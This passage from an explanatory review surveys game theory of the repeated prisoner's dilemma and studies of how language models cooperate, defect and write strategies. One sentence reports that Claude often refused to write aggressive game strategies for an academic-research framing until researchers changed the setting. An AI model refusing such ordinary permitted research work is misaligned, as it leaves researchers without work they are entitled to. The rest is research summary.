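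In a small population, tit-for-tat can sometimes spread by chance without starting as a cluster. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a model with 100 players in which tit-for-tat, starting with a single player among defectors, had a 1.3 per cent chance of eventually taking over. The chance would be 1 per cent if strategies made no difference to success.

Axelrod found that defectors can't use clusters in the same way. If a nice strategy has taken over and no single newcomer can do better than its players, no cluster of newcomers can either. The established players already earn R in every round, and the members of a cluster can't average more than that among themselves. Tit-for-tat can resist single newcomers only if δ ≥ 2/3 with the standard payoffs, as derived earlier for two players, so it can't do so at δ = 0.6.

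### Mistakes and forgiveness

All of this assumes that players never make mistakes. The table shows what happens when Alder accidentally skips its tests in round two, first if both companies play tit-for-tat and then if both play win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
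| Tit-for-tat: Alder | tests | skips by mistake | tests | skips | tests |
| Tit-for-tat: Birch | tests | tests | skips | tests | skips |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: Alder | tests | skips by mistake | skips | tests | tests |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: Birch | tests | tests | skips | tests | tests |

The tit-for-tat players' next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. It restores cooperation if a company tests when it meant to retaliate, and otherwise it leaves both defecting, as JOSS's second unprovoked defection did. If mistakes are rare and the game is very long, the pair spends half its time taking turns defecting, a quarter with both cooperating and a quarter with both defecting. Each company then averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are.

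Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but opponents can exploit it if g, the probability that it forgives, is too high. In a very long game, an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and an average of 3g in the next, which is better than steady cooperation if g is above 1/3. An opponent that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) per round, which is better than the 3 from steady cooperation only if g is above 1/2. With the standard payoffs, a player can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without making exploitation profitable. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

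Win-stay, lose-shift recovers faster, as the table shows. After the mistake, Alder earns T and repeats its move, while Birch earns S and changes. Both then earn P and switch back to testing. But a single round of punishment may not deter deliberate defection. A player that defects in every round against win-stay, lose-shift earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This is more than steady cooperation earns unless δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which equals 1 with the standard payoffs. If R were 4 instead of 3, δ would need to be only 1/3. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* says the strategy resists invasion by defectors, but this is true only for some payoffs.

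When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and several programs that had ranked in the middle rose to the top. Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original tournament, came tenth and beat tit-for-tat. It was a version of tit-for-tat with extra rules for escaping from alternating or mutual defection, which had helped little when no one made mistakes. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, since more contestants would probably have written such rules if they had expected reversed moves.

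### Why cooperation can collapse by itself

Forgiveness creates a different problem in a population. Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators can enter unnoticed. If players never make mistakes, both types earn the same, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance. If players do make mistakes, unconditional cooperators do better because they avoid long exchanges of retaliation.

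Unconditional cooperators also make the population easier to exploit. At δ = 0.9, a player who always defects earns 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, while the other players earn 30 from one another. A lone defector therefore does better than the rest once unconditional cooperators exceed 16/36 of the population, or about 44 per cent. Defectors then multiply, and the unconditional cooperators die out first because they earn nothing from a defector, while a tit-for-tat player earns 9. If enough tit-for-tat players remain, they can push the defectors back. Otherwise, defection takes over until tit-for-tat returns by chance or through a cluster of players who use it, and the cycle can start again.

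No single strategy can permanently prevent this. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a proof that every strategy is open to indirect invasion if players can adopt any strategy. In an indirect invasion, one new strategy spreads without doing any harm, which then allows a second to invade. Models with a stable winner usually allow only a limited set of strategies.

Results also depend on which new strategies tend to appear. Most models assume that a strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried other plausible assumptions that make some mutations more likely than others, and found less cooperation.

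Cooperation in a simulated population may therefore fall and stay low for reasons unrelated to scarcity or danger, even if the fall begins after a researcher introduces them. To attribute the fall to either one, the researcher would need to run the same population many times without it and see how often cooperation collapses anyway.

### Did the tournaments favour tit-for-tat?

Luck played a small part in tit-for-tat's second victory. Knight and colleagues ran the surviving code 25,000 times, and tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the tournaments, while Borufsen's program won 31 per cent. When they added every possible combination of up to four programs from a modern collection, tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on how many they added.

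Rapoport, Seale and Colman object that the first tournament's result depended on its format, scoring and payoffs. They took the original scores, divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent and another program won 25 per cent.

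But the scores suggest that both of those programs defected in the last two rounds. Each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat and left it with 595, as it would by defecting in rounds 199 and 200. Such a small advantage can decide a final between programs that otherwise cooperate throughout, but it depends on knowing when the game will end, which contestants in the second tournament did not know. The eight programs that Axelrod counted as nice won 99.7 per cent of the reanalysed tournaments, so this evidence counts much more against tit-for-tat's special status than against niceness.

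Rapoport and colleagues are less persuasive about scoring. If the winner were the program that outscored the most opponents, tit-for-tat would come last with no wins. The program with the most wins, twelve, averaged only 328 points. Counting wins makes sense in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would reward JOSS for beating tit-for-tat by 241 to 236 when each could have earned 600. Rapoport and colleagues are more persuasive about payoffs, citing simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

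The economist Ken Binmore makes a broader criticism in his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. He points out that game theorists already knew from the folk theorem that cooperation could be an equilibrium. He also notes that tit-for-tat ended up with only a little more than a sixth of the population in Axelrod's ecological simulation. Binmore cites work by Bruce Linster, who started the same 63 programs from all possible mixtures and found tit-for-tat the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. When Linster started instead with all 26 strategies simple enough for a machine with at most two internal states to play, more than half the population usually ended up playing grim trigger, which is nice and retaliatory but never forgives.

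Binmore also reports long simulations by Daniel Probst, in which new strategies kept appearing. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies did well at first, but what Binmore calls mean machines won in the long run. The simplest example is win-stay, lose-shift with an opening defection. It exploits an opponent that doesn't retaliate, but two players using it defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game. If Probst is right, evolution favours strategies that test for weakness before cooperating. Axelrod would then be wrong about niceness, but selfish players could still end up cooperating.

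Another objection, by John Nachbar, is that Axelrod's simulation used games of fixed length, in which defection is the only equilibrium. Binmore accepts this but doesn't think it invalidates the results, since none of the 63 programs exploited the fixed ending and Linster got similar results with an infinitely repeated game. Binmore also credits Axelrod with showing game theorists that evolution could help explain which of the many equilibria players reach.

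Knight and colleagues ran the widest test so far, adding Axelrod's entries to a modern collection for a total of 272 strategies. Learning algorithms had produced eleven of the top sixteen, and these eleven cooperated with other strong strategies and exploited weak ones. The best of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth. In this more varied field, strategies still did well by cooperating with opponents that would reciprocate, but they now did better by exploiting the rest. The results of tournaments between language models also depend on which strategies are entered.

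### Extortion

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a 2012 proof by the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. These strategies, which had gone unnoticed for decades, are called zero-determinant strategies after the algebra in the proof. The extortionate ones guarantee the player a larger share of everything the pair earns above mutual defection.

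Suppose Alder wants its average surplus over P to be three times Birch's. With the standard payoffs and a very long game, it can do this by testing with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both companies tested in the last round
- 1/2 if only Birch skipped its tests
- 7/26 if only Alder skipped its tests
- 0 if both skipped them

If Birch always tests, Alder tests in 7 rounds out of 11. Alder averages 3.73 points a round and Birch 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. If Birch always defects, both end up with 1 point a round and no surplus. If Birch cares only about its own score and can't make Alder change strategy, it does best by always testing, even though Alder gets most of the surplus.

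Extortion works badly against players who won't submit to it. In a long game, tit-for-tat makes both players' average scores equal, while extortion makes the extortioner's surplus above 1 point three times the other player's. Both conditions can hold only if the surpluses are zero, so an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player each get 1 point a round. Two extortioners also get 1 point each, because each one's surplus would have to be three times the other's. In a large population where most players reciprocate, an extortioner would earn about 1 point a round while the others earned about 3.

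In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) used evolutionary simulations and found that common strategies easily outcompete zero-determinant ones, which then evolve into less coercive forms. The exception was a population in which zero-determinant players could recognise one another and treat outsiders differently.

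In *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion succeeds only in very small populations, where outscoring one opponent counts for more. Generous zero-determinant strategies did much better in larger populations. Like an extortioner, a generous player fixes the relationship between the two players' average scores, but when those scores fall short of the score for mutual cooperation, the generous player's falls further. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's 63, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit-for-tat came fourth.

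The evidence from large populations is less reassuring for cases where the same few players always face each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) also simulated two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, whose members play only against the other group. Extortioners never meet others from their own group, so they avoid one of the disadvantages that limit extortion in a single population. Extortion could develop, even in large populations, when one group evolved faster than the other, but not when both evolved at the same pace.

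## How language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Nobody writes a rule for a language model to follow in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so researchers have to infer its strategy from its moves. The strategy they infer depends on how they collect those moves. Axelrod could look up the rule behind any move because his contestants submitted their strategies as programs.

### Two ways to find a model's strategy

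One method is to let a model play and record what it does. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies that did this. In one, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games. GPT-4 played much like grim trigger, but when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it became willing to resume cooperation after a defection.

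In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Fontana and colleagues paired three models with opponents that cooperated at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time. In a 100-round game against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began cooperating unconditionally after round 50, when it should have defected.

A model's strategy is often unclear from its recorded play. If two models cooperate in every round, the record doesn't show whether either would have retaliated against a defection, so tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all fit. Pal and colleagues therefore asked each model 50 times for its first move, and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The share of cooperative answers to each of the five questions gives a probability of cooperating, and the five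 probabilities define a strategy that depends only on the previous round. The researchers could then calculate how the model would do against any opponent, including one it had never played.

This method is limited because the researchers make up the previous round and the inferred strategy leaves out everything before it. Pal and colleagues also ran a version that described the last two rounds. When both players had just cooperated, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 trials if they had also cooperated in the round before, but in none if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round. A strategy based only on the last round can't represent this difference.

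### Five models and five questions

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. They used the standard payoffs but called the moves L and R and avoided the game's usual vocabulary. They told the models only that the interaction would last several rounds, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials.

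| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the other had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
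| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models would normally cooperate with one another from the start, so recorded games between them would rarely have shown that they respond differently to defection.

Forgiver, Claude's strategy, cooperates unless the other player has just exploited it. A constant defector receives alternating payoffs of 5 and 1 against it, just as it does against win-stay, lose-shift, so defecting beats steady cooperation whenever the game may end. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's remained equilibria when the game had a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round.

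They also calculated the results of tournaments among the five inferred strategies, under 15 versions of the experiment. Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15. Its success depended on the other four strategies, which usually cooperated too. Forgiver would average only half a point a round against a constant defector.

### When δ or the payoffs change

Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the chance that the game would end after each round, which set δ at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. At 0.5, the standard payoffs put cooperation exactly at the grim-trigger threshold, so a player with any doubt about its partner should defect. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated in the first round of all 50 trials, and GPT-5 did so in 49. Dal Bó's students cooperated only 27 per cent of the time at the same δ.

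Only Gemini and GPT-5 changed their play broadly as theory predicts. As δ fell, Gemini cooperated in the first round less often. GPT-5 became less likely to resume cooperation after exploiting the other player, doing so in 43 of 50 trials at δ = 0.99 but only 9 at δ = 0.5. Neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four values of δ. Llama played grim trigger at all four values, where it is an equilibrium, but did not respond to δ. Playing an equilibrium strategy is therefore poor evidence that a model has taken the length of the game into account.

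Llama also switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when it was told that the game had a 1 per cent chance of ending. Akata and colleagues had found that GPT-4 defected in every round when told of even a very small chance of ending, but Pal and colleagues saw nothing similar in GPT-4o.

Another set of trials varied the cost of cooperating, x. The payoffs were R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, which makes the grim-trigger threshold x/10. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.1 when x is 1, and at least 0.9 when x is 9. Gemini opened with cooperation in 46 of 50 trials at x = 1 and in 5 at x = 9. GPT-5 and GPT-4o kept opening with cooperation but generally forgave less as x rose. Claude played Forgiver at every x up to 9. Llama was erratic. As x rose from 1 to 4, the number of times it cooperated after the other player exploited it fell from 43 to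 13, rose to 30 and fell to 17.

At x = 10 the game is no longer a dilemma, because mutual cooperation earns no more points than mutual defection, and each player earns 10 points more by defecting whatever the other does. GPT-5 opened with cooperation in 8 of 50 trials. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama did so in all 50, although a player trying to maximize its points has no reason to.

### The known last round

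Pal and colleagues also had the models play one ten-round game in each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model against itself. When they told the models that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, and the other four cooperated to the end. No model defected earlier, so none followed backward induction.

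Defecting in the last round doesn't require backward induction, because that round is a single-round game. Claude and GPT-4o evidently could play one. When Pal and colleagues told them there would be one round and no further contact, neither cooperated in any of 50 trials. GPT-5 didn't either, while Gemini cooperated in 8 trials and Llama in all 50. Yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the last round of the ten-round game, where the incentives are identical. They may have continued the pattern of the nine cooperative rounds before it, or they may not have identified round ten as the last. Either way, their cooperation was probably less deliberate than it appears.

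### Tournaments with a stated chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used Axelrod's tournament format to study how language models play. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases. After a phase, strategies with above-average scores could gain copies, replacing those of weaker strategies. The models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and had to explain their reasoning before each move. Altogether they made 31,949 moves.

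The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table shows their cooperation rates, with the stopping probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 per cent converted to δ.

| Tournament | δ | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 0.9 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models | 0.75 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
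| Newer models | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, with a random player put back each phase | 0.9 | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Newer models and Claude 3 Haiku, with two other strategies | 0.9 | 92.5% | 95.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's model in the last tournament, cooperated 95.8 per cent of the time. It was also the most forgiving of the three models, cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini.

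At δ = 0.25, well below the grim-trigger threshold, Gemini defected almost every time. GPT-4o mini had no places left by the third phase. By the final phase, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection held the other eight.

Match length offers a simpler explanation for GPT-4o mini's higher cooperation rate when matches were expected to be shortest, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the model becoming more cooperative. At δ = 0.25, three matches in four end after one round, so the cooperation rate mostly measures opening moves, and a model that would retaliate rarely gets the chance. GPT-4o mini did retaliate in the longer matches, cooperating only 15.5 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9 after its opponent had exploited it. It still made a serious mistake by opening with cooperation when the match would probably end at once. Four of the five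 models in the experiment by Pal and colleagues did much the same at δ = 0.5.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and luck affects both how long matches last and which strategies survive. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 2 and 96 per cent at δ = 0.25, but it could easily explain the half-percentage-point difference between GPT-4o mini's rates at δ = 0.9 and 0.75. The models were also small, and newer ones have since superseded them.

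### What one added sentence can do

Pal and colleagues repeated their first experiment with one extra sentence in the instructions. When they told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five almost always defected. When they wrote "Be a saint", every model except Llama cooperated even after the other agent had exploited it.

With the added instruction "Maximize your own number of points", Claude defected in every trial. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, in 12 and 15 of 50 trials respectively. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. The added sentence did not change the game, because the original instructions already explained that a player's reward was its total points over all rounds. It could also lower scores, since two players who always defected would each earn 1 point a round instead of the 3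 they would earn by cooperating.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, but the newer ones cooperated in 77 to 88 per cent of moves in the two-model tournaments when δ was 0.75 or 0.9. The instructions differed in several ways.

| | Pal and colleagues | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise your own points, in an added sentence | Maximise your total score, in the standard instructions |
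| Length of the game | Several rounds | A stated chance of ending after each round |
| History | One made-up round | The match so far, up to 20 moves |
| Names of the moves | L and R | C and D |
| Explanation | Forbidden | Required before each move |

The last difference, whether a model reasons before it answers, does not fully explain which models cooperated. Reasoning first could help a model notice that defection will provoke retaliation, and GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues set to reason at length before answering, kept cooperating. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and it defected, while Llama 3.3 answers directly and kept cooperating.

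The models may also have interpreted the word "own" as a cue to be selfish. When Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their points but keep the other's welfare in mind, all five opened with cooperation every time, so asking for more points was not enough to cause defection. Pal and colleagues had also given every model a general instruction to follow specified goals, which may have strengthened the effect of any sentence that sounded like a goal. The letters C and D could have led the other study's models to draw on published advice to cooperate.

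The two studies also used different models, so their results don't show which difference mattered. Finding out would require changing one element at a time while keeping the model the same. Until then, it is reasonable to expect that when companies are simulated by telling language models to maximise profit, the instruction itself will produce some of the defection, even without scarcity or danger.

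### Differences between models and between studies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of the games concerned cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition.

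That 48-fold range compares models that faced different opponents, and a model that reciprocates will cooperate less on average if more of its opponents defect. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly small models that played one another as well as fixed strategies. Opus 4.6 was one of nine larger models that played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. Affonso also reports 54,560 trials in the first group and about 3,300 in the second, but only 51,906 in total.

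First moves provide a fairer comparison, because the opponent has not yet acted. Opus 4.6 cooperated on the first move at least 99 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. The models therefore do differ, although the exact ratio of their cooperation rates means little.

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, and the larger ones behaved very differently at the end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. The selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model behaves similarly, hiding its selfishness until it has nothing left to gain by cooperating. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not apply backward induction to these decisions.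 Pal and colleagues' single-round results support the second explanation, at least for an earlier Claude model. Sonnet 4 never cooperated when told that it would play only once, which would be odd if it valued cooperation for its own sake.

The behaviour of one version does not predict that of the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. The decline did not extend to all of OpenAI's newer models, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time.

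The same model can also behave very differently in different studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games and 85 per cent in the tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros with δ at 0.9. After an opponent had cooperated, Llama 3.3 cooperated 14 per cent of the time in Affonso's study and in 99 of 100 trials in the study by Pal and colleagues. In Affonso's study, it cooperated more often, 22 per cent of the time, after an opponent had defected, which would reward opponents for defecting.

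The studies used different games, opponents and instructions, and allowed different amounts of randomness in the models' answers. A cooperation rate therefore describes how a model behaved in a particular experiment, and researchers need a baseline from the same experiment to measure how scarcity changes that rate.

### Higher and lower stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives a selfish player no new reason to defect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scaling changes how language models play. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages and knew when the games would end. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10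 and gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality.

All three models cooperated less at the lowest stakes than at the other two levels. The share of GPT-4o's games that looked like constant defection fell from about 49 per cent at the lowest stakes to 21 per cent at the highest, while Mistral Large hardly changed. Across all stakes, constant defection was also more common in Arabic (30 per cent of the play that Huynh and colleagues could classify) than in English (22 per cent).

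Huynh and colleagues identified strategies with a classifier trained on simulated play of four: constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The classifier therefore could not identify grim trigger, the strategy that Pal and colleagues found in GPT-4o. About a quarter of the sequences it classified with confidence fitted more than one strategy, a common problem when inferring strategies from recorded play. The drop in cooperation at low stakes is more certain than the classifications, because they could measure it directly from the moves.

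They contrast their results with an evolutionary model in which constant defection takes over as the stakes rise. But players in that model copy one another with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs, so multiplying the payoffs by ten makes selection ten times as strong. This effect doesn't occur in a game between two language models, because neither copies anyone. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence about how language models reason than it first appears.

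If a researcher represents scarcity by shrinking all the payoffs, language models may cooperate less simply because the numbers are smaller, even when neither player is closer to ruin.

### Recall or reasoning

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including the results of Axelrod's tournaments. A model may cooperate because it learned from this writing that tit-for-tat does well, or because it calculated that cooperating would raise its score in the current game. Both processes can lead to the same move in a familiar game, but they can lead to different moves when the usual advice is wrong.

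Payne and Alloui-Cros give three arguments that the models were reasoning rather than repeating memorised play. First, the games ended at random times and the opponents were unfamiliar, some of them other language models, so the models could not have followed a memorised sequence of moves. Second, the models played differently from one another, although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. Third, their written explanations referred to the length of the game and the opponent's behaviour in ways that matched their moves.

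The first argument rules out memorised games, but a model could still have memorised a rule such as tit-for-tat, which needs no knowledge of the opponent. Differences between models could also come from the later stages of training, when companies shape how a model behaves, rather than from different reasoning about the game.

The explanations provide better evidence, especially when they contain errors. In the tournament with δ at 0.25, Payne and Alloui-Cros examined a sample in which 146 of Gemini's explanations mentioned how long the match might last. Gemini cooperated after only one of them, in which it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. The wrong figure would have made cooperation more attractive, so the calculation seems to have influenced the move. But the same explanation also cited tit-for-tat's success in repeated games, so Gemini was using recall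 as well.

A model's explanation can also include a relevant fact without taking its implications into account. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, then cooperated to build trust, even though there would probably be no later rounds in which to benefit from that trust.

Pal and colleagues tried to limit recall by calling the moves L and R, but payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are so well known that a model could recognise the game anyway. Their unusual versions are more informative. When they described two previous rounds, a much less studied case, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still gave cooperative strategies that were equilibria, while Gemini and Llama did not. Three models still opened with cooperation at x = 10, where it had lost its advantage, and four cooperated in a known final round. Habit and calculation favour different moves in these two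 cases, and most of the models followed habit. GPT-5 was the exception in both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was another at δ = 0.25, so at least some models can stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them.

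## Whether cooperation survives selection, learning and changing partners

A language model that cooperates out of habit can keep cooperating as long as earning less has no consequences. Outside an experiment, users may switch to agents that earn more, developers may train agents to raise their scores, and an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. Any of these could end cooperation that looked stable in a short game between fixed partners.

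### Selection among strategies that models write

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies, as Axelrod's contestants did, instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. The researchers repeated all this with three kinds of prompt:

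- The default prompt described the game and asked for a strategy.
- The refine prompt had the model criticise its own strategy and rewrite it.
- The prose prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and had the model adapt its plan to the game afterwards.

In one disguise, the players were academic researchers who could share or hide their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for them, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

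They then simulated selection in a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. In each match, a player used a strategy picked at random from the 25 with its attitude. After all the players had met, the simulation copied one of them, favouring those with higher total scores, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. These steps repeated until only one attitude remained. If attitude made no difference to scores, an attitude that began with four of the 12 players would take over in a third of the runs.

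With GPT-4o's default strategies, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs when they began with four places in the population and in 66 per cent when they began with eight. Aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other and a little over 2 against the rest. Cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 against the rest. With four aggressive players in the population, a cooperative player therefore averages about 2.5 points and an aggressive one 2.1. With eight, both average 1.94, so selection favours neither, and the 66 per cent is almost exactly what chance alone would produce. With nine, selection would favour aggression, so there is an invasion threshold like the one for tit-for-tat.

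Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer American models and 500 runs per condition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did the same with four Chinese models. The table shows how often aggressive players took over when players made no mistakes.

| Model | Default, 4 of 12 aggressive | Prose, 4 of 12 | Refine, 4 of 12 | Default, 8 of 12 aggressive | Prose, 8 of 12 | Refine, 8 of 12 |
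|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 28% |
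| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% | 19% | 36% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% | 17% | 57% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% | 45% | 70% | 55% |

Selection worked against aggression in all 30 combinations of model and prompt when aggressive players started as a third of the population, and in 29 of the 30 when they started as two thirds. The result is strong, but the matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gives retaliation plenty of time to work.

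Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than anything else the experiment recorded. The table only weakly supports this. Google's two models differ by 12 percentage points in the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini have the same figure. Changing the prompt also affects the outcome at least as much as changing the company does. When aggressive players began with eight places, they took over in 12 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies and 59 per cent with its refined ones. A model's country of origin predicts even less, since the four newer American models and the four Chinese models both average 5 per cent in the first column.

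The refined strategies did better partly because they were less aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's default aggressive strategies averaged 1 point a round against one another, which means constant mutual defection, but its refined aggressive strategies averaged 2.4. A population taken over by "aggressive" players can therefore still get most of the benefits of cooperation.

The labels cause a similar problem for cooperative players. They were the most common winners in 10 of 12 combinations for the newer American models and 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones, but neutral strategies cooperated almost as much, so it hardly matters which of the two won. The count is also unreliable. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the Chinese models' strategies into programs, and when Zúñiga Bolívar had a DeepSeek model redo about a tenth of them, the count rose from 6 to 9. The share of runs won by aggressive players never changed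 by more than 4 percentage points.

Mistakes helped aggression much more. When every move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive players took over more often than they did without mistakes in all 30 combinations that began with four of them, and more often than chance would predict in 11. With Qwen3-Max's default strategies, the share of runs they took over rose from 1 to 44 per cent. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make exploitation harder to recognise. Mistakes also reduce what cooperators gain from one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round against each other without mistakes and 2.07 with them.

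These simulations used small populations and allowed no new strategies after the start, which limits what they can establish. Without new strategies, they could not reproduce the slow collapse in which unconditional cooperators spread and defectors then exploit them. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, in which hundreds of agents adopted one another's strategies. In that study, newer models made outcomes worse. Nobody has yet shown whether population size or the selection method explains the difference.

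### When partners change

Selection favoured cooperation in those simulations because each pair played 1,000 rounds together. A player that meets a stranger every time can't retaliate against the one who exploited it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile, including one for players who change partners.

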